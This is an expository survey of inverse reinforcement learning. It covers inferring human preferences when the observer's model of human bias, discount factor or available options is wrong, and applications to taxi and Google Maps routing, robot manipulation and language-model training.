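In a driving simulation, a short-sighted driver reveals more about her preferences than one who plans further ahead. The driver has to merge, and she has one of four possible rewards, which differ in how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two other cars in every case, so her behaviour provides only 0.004 nats of information about her reward, out of a possible $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. If she plans three steps ahead, she also merges when she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake when she cares a lot. Her behaviour then provides 0.696 nats, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

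These benefits can disappear when the observer's model of the person is wrong. In the random environments, observers who assumed Boltzmann rationality when the person had another bias sometimes did worse than if they had ignored her behaviour and kept their prior. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she can't see the larger one behind it, and the observer then concludes that the two are worth about the same. Observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality.

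Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour reveals more about what they want. This might work for teaching a robot, because the observer would know which bias to expect. It doesn't help with the mistakes people make in everyday life, where the observer would have to get a model of their biases some other way.

### Assumptions that could narrow the choice

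Mindermann and Armstrong leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them would allow an observer to infer the rest from data.

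One possible assumption is that people act near-optimally, and Shah and colleagues' results suggest that it can help a lot when mistakes are modest. But an observer who assumed this would wrongly take Bob's decades of smoking as strong evidence that he values it. The observer could add an assumption about addiction, but would then need others for habit, denial, peer pressure and so on.

Another option is to use evidence about how a person reaches a decision. The theorem doesn't cover such evidence, because it treats a planner only as a relation between rewards and policies. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Whether this reveals anything about his values may depend on what happened in his mind beforehand, which a video doesn't show. Brain measurements might distinguish a reflex from a deliberate choice, or a maximiser from someone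 following a fixed rule. But if they showed a strong craving when Bob sees a cigarette, someone would still have to decide whether a craving counts as a value.

A different proposal is to limit how complicated the reward can be. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post from January 2026, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution compressed motivation into a small number of channels. It uses Abbeel and Ng's formula for a sufficient number of demonstrated paths $m$ when the reward depends on $k$ features:

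$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return and $\delta$ is the probability of exceeding it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 21 billion paths for 1,000 features and 120 million for 10, nearly 200 times fewer. The post expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

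The numbers are doubtful. The formula gives a sufficient number of paths, but doesn't show that fewer would fail. The post also describes $\varepsilon = 0.1$ as a 10% tolerance, but $\varepsilon$ is an absolute amount of return. With rewards of at most 1, the return can reach 100 at this discount factor, so the tolerance is 0.1%. Accepting a loss of 10, which is 10% of that maximum, would reduce the 21 billion paths to about 2 million.

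Commenters questioned whether having few dimensions makes values simple. The post's supporters pointed to language models in which one or a few internal directions seem to track how good or bad something is. One commenter replied that models probably have only a few directions for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the model already represents what it refers to.

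Even if values have few dimensions, that doesn't let an observer tell them apart from mistakes. With a single feature, such as minutes in the car, the observer can't tell a driver who minimises a reward of +1 per minute from one who maximises a reward of −1 per minute. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is also only relative to the demonstrator, so a learner that met it after watching Bob could smoke as much as he does.

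More recent theory assumes that people will eventually act well, not that they already do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve with practice. It models improvement either as the learner's average loss, compared with the best fixed policy, shrinking towards zero or as her behaviour converging to an optimal Boltzmann policy. It proves guarantees for some inference algorithms and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

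If we assume that a person gets steadily better at pursuing their goal, we can rule out a reversed reward, because they would be getting steadily worse at pursuing the opposite goal. Assuming only that their average loss shrinks still allows a reward of zero, under which no behaviour loses anything. Neither assumption fits someone like Bob, who makes the same mistake all his life.

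## How far off is the reward when the model of the human is slightly wrong?

Any model of how people choose is at best approximately true, so an observer needs to know how the error in the reward grows with the error in the model. Researchers have proved some results in which the two grow in proportion, so that better psychology steadily produces better rewards. They have also proved results in which a tiny error in the model can reverse the inferred preferences, so that even a nearly correct model guarantees very little.

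Most of the examples below use three roads to the office: a motorway that takes 10 minutes, a side road that takes 20 and a country lane that takes 40. Each minute has a reward of −1, and the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$.

### Errors that leave the best plan unchanged

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The person has a reward $R^*$ and acts according to a function $g$, while the observer assumes a function $f$. With unlimited data, the observer arrives at a reward $R_h$ that satisfies

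$$f(R_h) = g(R^*).$$

The assumed model is robust to the error if $R_h$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use a lenient standard of equivalence, under which the two rewards must have the same optimal policies, and a strict one, under which they must rank all policies in the same order. (They also require that the assumed model works when it is correct, and that it can explain any policy the person might follow.)

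The optimality model isn't robust to any error, even by the lenient standard. If the driver takes the side road one morning in a hundred, an observer who thinks all her actions are optimal has to conclude that the motorway and the side road are equally good.

Boltzmann rationality is much more forgiving. By the lenient standard, it is robust as long as the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. Suppose the driver takes the motorway on 50% of mornings, the lane on 30% and the side road on 20%. These percentages don't fit the Boltzmann model with her true reward. The observer still correctly infers that the motorway is best, but wrongly infers that the lane is better than the side road. If the motorway closes, a planner using this reward will send her down the lane, which takes 20 minutes longer.

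By the strict standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of $\beta$, which rescales the reward without changing how it ranks policies. The maximum causal entropy model is likewise robust only to a wrong weight on entropy.

The two models aren't interchangeable either. In the example of the three routes across town, suppose the driver follows maximum causal entropy but the observer assumes she is Boltzmann-rational. The observer will infer a preference of 0.69 that she doesn't have for the turn that leads to two of the routes. If she prefers the third route by less than 0.69, the observer will get her favourite route wrong.

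### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Equivalence is a blunt test, because it treats a trivial error and a disastrous one alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace it with a distance from *STARC* (2023). Calculating the distance takes three steps:

1. For each reward, consider every version that differs from it only by potential shaping or by redistribution among next states, and pick the version whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares.
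2. Rescale each result to length 1, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the ordinary straight-line distance between them.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

For a single choice between three roads, shaping adds the same number to each road's reward, so the smallest version averages zero. The true rewards of −10, −20 and −40 become 13.3, 3.3 and −16.7, then 0.62, 0.15 and −0.77 after rescaling. After the same steps, the rewards inferred from the 50%, 20% and 30% shares become 0.73, −0.68 and −0.05. Half the distance between the two rescaled lists is 0.55.

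This number is useful because it limits regret. Let $R_1$ be the true reward, $R_2$ the inferred one, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ the expected returns under each. If a planner switches from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that the inferred reward ranks at least as high, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $U$ is a constant. Switching from the side road to the lane loses 20 minutes out of a possible range of 30, or 67%, so $U$ must be at least 1.2 here.

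There is also a lower limit of the same form, so if the distance is large, some switch that looks good under the inferred reward must cause a large loss. But a planner might never make that switch. With all three roads open, it would choose the motorway and lose nothing, despite the distance of 0.55. The distance also depends on the dynamics and the discount factor, so a small distance on the old roads guarantees nothing about new ones.

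### Nearly identical drivers with opposite preferences

Skalse and Abate use this distance to describe exactly which errors are tolerable. The reward inferred with the Boltzmann model is within $\varepsilon$ of the person's true reward only if she behaves exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would with some reward within $\varepsilon$ of hers. This condition is hard to check for a real person, so they also ask whether it is enough for her policy to be close to the one the model predicts.

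Two almost identical policies can come from very different rewards. Suppose one driver gains 0.02 by taking the motorway instead of another road, and a second driver loses 0.02. With $\beta = 1$, the first takes the motorway on 50.5% of mornings and the second on 49.5%. Their policies are almost the same, but the distance between their rewards is 1 because their preferences are opposite. Even if the model were exactly right, an observer would need about 40,000 mornings for a share of 50.5% to be two standard errors above 50%.

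Skalse and Abate prove that this happens with every behavioural model in which small changes to the reward cause small changes to the policy, including the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models. No limit on how much the policy changes, however strict, can guarantee a distance below 1. Skalse and Abate agree that the example with tiny rewards isn't very worrying, but ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make the rewards large while the preference stays tiny.

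These cases seem less alarming to me than the theorem sounds. A preference of 0.02 is worth about a second of driving, so getting it backwards hardly matters on the original roads. The distance makes the error look total because it rescales every preference to the same length.

But small changes in behaviour can also cause serious errors when a driver's preferences are strong. Given the true rewards of the three roads, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the motorway on more than 99.99% of mornings. She takes the side road about once in 22,000 mornings and practically never takes the lane. Now suppose she also takes the lane one morning in 10,000 to visit a friend, which is about once in a 40-year career. An observer who knows her whole policy and fits a separate reward to each road infers that the lane is better than the side road by about 0.8. If the motorway closes, the planner sends her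 down the lane, and she loses 20 minutes every morning.

A simpler reward would have avoided this. If the observer assumes that the reward is $-w$ per minute and fits only $w$, the visits to her friend lower the estimate from 1 to about 0.8, and the planner still chooses the side road.

### A slightly wrong discount factor or map

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that the standard models aren't robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, but presumed that a small error in either would still give a nearly correct reward. Their 2024 paper shows that, however small the error, we can't guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

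For the discount factor, the proof uses potential shaping. Suppose we add 900 to the reward for the first half of a two-step road and subtract 1,000 from the second half. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the changes cancel, since $900 - 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 0$, and the driver behaves as before. With $\gamma = 0.91$, the same changes make the road worse by 10. Two rewards can therefore produce the same behaviour at one discount factor and nearly opposite rankings at the other. An observer who sees that behaviour can't infer a reward within 0.5 of both.

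(Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly perpendicular, or unrelated. By their formula, perpendicular rewards are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. This is still a large error.)

Wrong dynamics cause the same problem through redistribution. The motorway rewards, for example, fitted the commuter's choices equally well until the roadworks began. In Skalse and Abate's example, two rewards produce the same behaviour on a slippery grid, but once the grid stops being slippery, one sends the agent right and the other left.

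In the discount example, an error of 0.01 makes a difference of 10 only because the rewards are around 1,000. If the observer knew that no potential exceeded 10, the same error could shift the comparison between these roads by only 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the person's true reward.

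### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$, such as $w$ in the example above, and infer the values that make the recorded actions most probable. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$, and error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's actual action probabilities $\pi^*$ and the assumed ones $\tilde\pi$.

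Hong and colleagues first show that, for any problem with continuous actions and any dataset, they can construct a person whose policy is as close as they like to the assumed one, but whose inferred parameters have a squared error more than half the largest possible. In one example, the actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the dataset contains one action. The person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around that action, but only if her true parameter is close to 0. The observer sees the action and infers a parameter close to 1. They consider such cases unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

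Their positive result assumes that the policies are strongly log-concave. This means that, as the parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward at a rate of at least some constant $c > 0$. Under this condition, they bound the expected error by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

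where the average on the right is over the states that the person visits. Halving the divergence halves this limit.

Hong and colleagues assume that both the person's behavior and the model of it are log-concave, but with unlimited data only the model needs to be. Under the model, the inferred reward parameters predict the person's actions at least as well as the true parameters do. Because the model is log-concave, their advantage in expected log-likelihood is at least $c/2$ times the squared error in the parameters. This advantage can't exceed the divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and the model's probabilities under the true parameters, because no model predicts the actions better than the actual probabilities do. The squared error is therefore at most $2/c$ times the divergence.

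The observer can check the condition without knowing how people really behave, but common models can fail it. Roughly, the condition rules out an action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises and then more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is optimal if the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The person in this example acts almost optimally, so the failure doesn't require a strange bias.

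The bound also depends on the size of $c$. For a choice between two roads whose rewards differ by at most 1, the Boltzmann model gives $c \approx 0.20$, so the squared error is at most about 10 times the divergence. If the rewards can differ by up to 10, the multiplier is about 44,000, because a driver with such a strong preference almost never takes the worse road. For example, the behaviour of the driver who visits her friend diverges from the model by only about 0.002 nats, but the inferred reward for the lane is wrong by about 21.

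### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues also tested how fast the error grows in practice. They used three 8 × 4 gridworlds in which an agent could head for a distant goal for a reward of 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint for a reward of 1. Lava squares trapped the agent with no reward, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. The observer inferred the goal's reward from 64 candidates between 1 and 4.

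Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of an unintended move, so they took the dangerous route to the goal too readily. Others discounted the future more steeply than the true discount factor of 0.98 implies, so they favoured the waypoint. In both cases, small divergences from the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

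These results are more informative than the theory's upper bounds for such biases. If a demonstrator in this gridworld used a discount factor of 0.97 instead of 0.98, the formula would allow a divergence of about 670 nats, far more than such a small difference is likely to cause.

The researchers then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 possible values. Simulated demonstrators either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways or had not finished learning the game. The researchers repeated each test with 10 datasets of 10,000 observations each. Again, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

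In the test with real people, 10 volunteers played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then gradually changed the observer's model from near-optimal play to this policy by raising the probability that it chose actions as the imitation policy did. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the model improved, with no sudden failures.

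This is encouraging, but success was easier in this test than it would be in most applications. The model was improved by mixing in the exact policy it was supposed to match, so it was bound to end up right. Psychologists can't improve a model of people this directly, and may fix one bias while leaving another that the first had partly cancelled out. The test was also easier because the observer had to infer only one number.

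### What would have to be true of people

The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they measure error differently. The drivers whose preferences differ by 0.02 in opposite directions have nearly equal parameters, so Hong and colleagues would count confusing them as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate count it as the largest possible one. They object that rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders, and that a large difference in parameters can be harmless if one reward is a positive multiple of the other.

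They also ask for different guarantees. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee for every possible reward, including those that differ by very large shaping terms. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single set of parameters, which removes those terms. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity normally holds.

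Both can be right, because a method can improve steadily in typical cases and still have no guarantee in the worst case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) itself cites the simulations by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them.

The optimistic result applies to a person only if the observer's parameters can represent her reward and her behaviour determines the values of those parameters. This is plausible when the observer is inferring the position of a landing pad, but much less so when it is inferring everything she cares about. She would also have to choose inferior options often enough to show how much worse she finds them.

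Finally, her behaviour would have to be close to what the model predicts from her true reward. Bob, the smoker who doesn't value smoking, fails this condition badly if the model assumes that he is nearly rational. The observer can't detect the failure from his behaviour alone, because that would require knowing his true reward, which the impossibility argument shows behaviour doesn't reveal.

Recent work on estimation doesn't remove this difficulty. Van der Laan and colleagues prove error bounds for their estimator assuming that people follow the maximum entropy model. If people don't, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be theirs. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) calls inference from behaviour highly brittle when the model is wrong. Like Shah and colleagues, it proposes using tasks with known rewards, but its algorithm learns to map behaviour directly to reward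 instead of modelling how people plan. The method still depends on people making similar errors across tasks.

A plan can be bad even when the error in the reward parameters is small. Hong and colleagues note that some new environments amplify small differences between rewards, so they can't put an upper bound on the loss from planning without knowing where the planner will use the reward.

### A wrong list of options

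An observer can correctly model how a person chooses but be wrong about which options she had, as with the driver who had never heard of the train. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) classifies such errors by which options the observer omits or adds, and by whether the person had the best option.

They tested such errors on four 20 × 20 grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best path from her own set of options, and a robot inferred her reward using a different set. The table shows how much true return the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her actual options. A negative number means the mistake helped. Each row covers 24 cases.

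| Robot's list of options | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits some of hers | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Adds some she lacks | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Adds some she lacks | No | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Omits some and adds others | No | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The top two rows show opposite results. If the person would choose the same path from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is then zero if both versions are equally likely. But either mistake can still do harm in a particular case, and a robot that always omits options gets no gains to offset its losses.

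The bottom row is far worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a driver knows only a 30-minute road and a 60-minute road, and takes the first. An observer who thinks she could choose between 10, 20 and 30 minutes sees her pick the longest trip, and infers that she enjoys driving. If the observer's list also included the 60-minute road, the four trips would average 30 minutes, and the best-fitting conclusion would be that she doesn't care about time. That conclusion is still wrong, but a planner using it wouldn't favor long trips.

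Such reversals were rare in the experiment. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, and one case with a regret of 24.7 accounts for about half of the mean in the bottom row. The researchers also drew the sets of options at random, which isn't how people overlook things.

A fifth grid used a more realistic bias. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot's model of her choices also included a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot therefore misread her long route through some lava as a preference, and the regret was 0.67.

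Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since the worst reversals can happen when the list omits options the person was actually choosing from. They also suggest that the robot ask the person about its list when her choice looks implausible. In the driver's case, asking whether she knew about the 10-minute road would be enough.

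## On which problems does the method work well?

Inverse reinforcement learning works best on narrow tasks where the observer already knows roughly what people are trying to do. Route choice is the clearest example, because each trip has a known destination, a map shows most of the possible routes, and drivers leave millions of complete records.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their maximum entropy algorithm on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each transition between segments. The researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular. They fitted the reward to a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

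The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Each destination creates a slightly different MDP, but the researchers assumed that the same weights applied to all of them, so every trip helped to fit the same 22 weights. They compared the result with three alternatives. The first chose the fastest route, given the speed of each road. The second, maximum margin planning, fit weights that made the recorded routes clearly better than any others. The third used the Boltzmann model.

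| Model | Average share of each route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann model (best route under its weights) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning the weights helped much more than choosing between the last two models did. The drivers worked at all hours, but none of the 22 features described traffic, so the weights are averages over quiet and congested roads.

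### Two hundred million states

Barnes and colleagues applied IRL to the road network in Google Maps, which has about 200 million states. They used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. The average drive took 13 minutes and covered about 100 road segments.

Learning a reward is convenient for route planning because one reward per road segment works for every destination, whereas a policy would need separate instructions for each. An ordinary graph search over the stored rewards then finds the best route between any two places a person requests.

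Training is harder because maximum entropy includes every possible route, even ones that go in circles, and this can make it fail. Suppose each junction has two roads that lead to other such junctions, and each road has reward $r$. Each extra step doubles the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each path by $e^r$. Unless $r$ is below $-\ln 2 \approx -0.69$, the total weight grows without limit, and the model predicts that drivers will wander forever.

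Barnes and colleagues' algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), considers many routes nearby and only the best route further away. For each recorded trip, it does the following:

1. Use the current rewards to find the value of the best route to the destination from every junction.
2. Update these values $H$ times with the soft Bellman equation, so that they reflect the variety of options over the next $H$ steps.
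3. Build a policy that makes noisy choices for $H$ steps and then follows the best route to the destination.
4. From each point on the recorded route, predict where a driver would go under this policy. Then predict where she would go if she first took the recorded turn and followed the policy afterwards.
5. Adjust the reward to favour the segments that are more common in the predictions that begin with the recorded turn.

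This is the Boltzmann model when $H = 1$ and maximum entropy when $H$ is unlimited. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, $H = 2$ covers both junctions, so each route gets a probability of 1/3. Barnes and colleagues found in their tests that $H = 10$ gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. They suggest that people may also plan this way, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest.

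The researchers also divided the world into regions, each with its own reward model, and simplified the road graph by merging segments where drivers have no choice of route. Training the final model on a large cluster still took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor.

### How large was the improvement?

Google measured success by the match rate, the percentage of trips in which the person travelled exactly the recommended route. For driving worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of trips. Google's existing method, which added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.8%, and RHIP matched 49.6%. RHIP's gain over the existing method was just under 7 percentage points, which is the reported relative gain of 16%. The average overlap between the two routes, a more lenient measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1%.

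The 24% gain for mopeds and scooters seems to come from nine test cities, where the match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, calls this gain global, but the technical paper reports two-wheeler data weren't available globally.

RHIP itself contributed little to the accuracy, while the reward model mattered more. In the test cities, RHIP matched 50.3% of drives and maximum entropy matched 50.1% with the same type of reward model. RHIP matched only 45.5% with a simple linear reward, but 49.3% when every road segment had its own adjustable number.

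Some of these numbers correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google had marked a road as private because it has a gate, and sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed and drivers regularly used the road, so the algorithm learned a large positive reward for that segment. This improved the recommended route, but the reward now contains a fact about the gate, which is unrelated to what drivers want. If someone closed the gate permanently, the reward would still favour the road until Google updated it. This is the same problem as storing an advantage as a reward, although frequent updates make it less serious.

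### What the match rate doesn't measure

A higher match rate shows that the recommendations are closer to what people do, not that people arrive sooner or are happier with their trips. Recommending a faster road that drivers don't know about lowers the match rate. If drivers all take the same congested road, a planner can get a perfect match rate by recommending it. Barnes mentions improvements for users in live experiments, but gives no figures for travel time or satisfaction.

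The trips also came from people using Google's navigation at the time, some of whom may have taken a route because the app suggested it. If those suggestions came from the old method, they would have raised its match rate, so the true improvement could be larger than the reported one. But once the new method makes the suggestions, later data will favour it in the same way. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL and imitation in transport research, notes that researchers can mistake this kind of platform effect for a stable preference. It also warns that the raw size of a neural network's reward is not a measure of economic welfare, and recommends testing whether rewards stay the same across environments. In Google's data, reward models trained in one region predicted routes less well in others, which could be due to local tastes or local map errors.

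The model accounts for traffic only through travel times predicted from past traffic, because engineering constraints kept Barnes and colleagues from using live predictions. It has no variable for the number of cars on a road, so it can't predict congestion caused by its own recommendations. The extra traffic could affect its recommendations only after becoming part of the historical data.

### Robots that recover from mistakes

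Behaviour cloning is a simpler alternative to IRL, but its small errors add up. Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps, never recovers, and loses 1 point on every later step. Its expected loss is about 5 points in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. If it could recover from each mistake within five steps, the losses would be about 0.5 and 1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result, a bound on cloning's regret that grows with the square of the task's length.

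*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) uses IRL to teach robots to recover from mistakes. The system, SAILOR, starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations, which proposes the next few movements. A learned model of the environment predicts what would happen if the robot changed these movements slightly. A reward model, trained to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's, then scores each prediction. The robot makes the first movement of the best plan and plans again.

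The researchers tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, such as opening a door and putting a can in the right bin, with between 1 and 100 demonstrations depending on the task. On every task and with every amount of data, SAILOR succeeded more often than a strong cloning method trained on the same demonstrations. On the tasks where they gave the cloning method 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations, its performance often levelled off without catching up to SAILOR's.

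However, SAILOR also had between 100,000 and 500,000 steps of practice in the simulator, while the cloned policy had none. For the can task, this is at least 2,500 attempts. That much practice is easy to run in simulation, but a robot practicing in a real kitchen would break many dishes. The results therefore show that a learned reward can help a robot improve through practice, but not that it works better than cloning when practice is impossible.

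Jain and colleagues also tested whether a more thorough search would find plans that scored well but failed. SAILOR's success rate didn't fall when it considered eight times as many candidate plans as in training. This is a useful check, but it used the same tasks SAILOR had trained on, so it provides little evidence of how SAILOR would perform in a new kitchen.

Self-driving cars are a harder test because other people share the road. *TreeIRL*, a 2025 paper on urban driving, argues that it is hard to balance the many goals of driving with hand-written rules or rewards, and that IRL could infer the balance from human drivers. It cites an earlier system, DriveIRL, that drove a real car in Las Vegas comfortably and in a humanlike way. But IRL isn't the only way to improve on copying human drivers. The paper also credits Gigaflow, which relies on massive amounts of reinforcement learning in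 simulation, with surpassing the previous best results on several driving benchmarks.

### Language models that learn from expert answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies IRL to language models with a method that needs only questions and expert answers. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer. A critic compares this answer with the expert's and tries to identify the expert's, or declares a tie. The model gets a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and a smaller one for a tie. The same neural network serves as both model and critic, and is trained in both roles by reinforcement learning.

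The critic compares two answers because a critic that sees only one can do no better than guess once the model's answers are as good as the expert's. Those guesses make training unstable.

The researchers compared their method with supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behaviour cloning. For tasks where a program could check the answers, they also trained a model with that program as its reward. The tasks were Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (general mathematics problems) and poetry. The poetry score is the percentage of poems that the judge preferred to the expert's.

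| Task and model size | Copying expert answers | IRL | Reward from a checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not available |

These are large gains over copying, although the models are small by current standards and another language model, GPT-5, judged the poems. Part of the gain probably comes from learning to reason before answering, since the copied answers included no reasoning. Another method, which had no critic and rewarded any reasoning that made the expert's answer more likely, reached 49.3% on DeepMath, almost halfway from copying's score to IRL's.

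The critic was also useful after training, for choosing among a model's answers. Cai and colleagues had the smallest model answer each DeepMath question 16 times and used the critic to pick one answer by knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%, even though the comparisons included no expert answers. However, the questions were of the same kind the critic had trained on.

Copying and IRL differ less than these results suggest. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL, so a copied policy also implies a reward. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the copying method differs in that it does not train on its own answers and has no critic that responds to them.

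### Conditions for success

These cases have several things in common that make IRL more likely to work:

- **Known dynamics.** The planner can predict what its actions will do, from a map or a simulator, or because adding a word to a text has a known effect.
- **Informative features.** The reward can depend on what matters to the demonstrator.
- **Competent demonstrators.** Taxi drivers, skilled robot operators and expert writers mostly achieve what they are trying to do.
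- **Many complete episodes.** The observer sees whole trips, tasks or answers, including how they end.
- **Familiar conditions.** The planner works in situations similar to those in the data.
- **A check on success.** Someone can find out whether the result is good without relying on the inferred reward.

No case meets all the conditions perfectly. For example, Google's road model leaves out the effect of its own advice, and nobody has an objective test for a good poem. But the conditions get much harder to meet as the goal gets broader.

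| Condition | A commuter's route | A household robot | A person's values in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | Roads, but only some traffic | After a lot of practice | Rarely |
| Informative features | Mostly | For a specific chore | Nobody has a full list |
| Competent demonstrators | Yes, unless they don't know about a jam | For most chores | Often not |
| Many complete episodes | Yes | If someone records them | Few long-term plans |
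| Familiar conditions | On ordinary days | Less so in a new home | Not for major changes |
| A check on success | Travel time is easy to measure | Easy for the chore, harder for side effects | No agreed test |

The commuter's planner fails on unusual days and when many people use it. Better traffic forecasts could plausibly fix the first problem and a model of other drivers the second, and we can measure whether these changes improve travel times.

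A household robot could learn to load a dishwasher from demonstrations and practice, and anyone can see whether the dishes are inside. Side effects are harder to learn and to check. If no cat walked through the kitchen during the demonstrations, the data don't show that a person would have stopped for one. The robot might then learn a reward that gives no weight to avoiding the cat, and counting clean dishes wouldn't reveal the problem.

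When the goal is to learn a person's values, every condition is in doubt, and problems with the other conditions are harder to fix without a way to check what was learned. Cai and colleagues could count correct answers, so they would have noticed if their critic had learned the wrong standard, but an observer of a person's values has nothing similar to count. The checking programs also gave better results than IRL where they were available. IRL therefore seems most useful for tasks where success is hard to define in code but people can recognise it.

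### What data would an observer need to learn values?

Google's 110 million training trips contain roughly 10 billion road segments, or about 30 for each of the 360 million parameters in its reward model. All this data is about one kind of decision, which route to take. There is often the least data on the decisions that reveal the most about a person's values. Someone who commutes twice a day for 40 years makes about 18,000 trips, but she may choose a career only two or three times.

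Inferring a person's values would take data from many parts of her life, not just more records of the same kind, because people apply different values in different settings. Someone who bargains hard at work may be generous with friends, so an observer who sees only her work email could misjudge her. The data would also need to include what she knew and what else she could have done, since otherwise an observer could mistake ignorance for preference. They would need to show outside pressures too, since a person may laugh at her manager's jokes without finding them funny.

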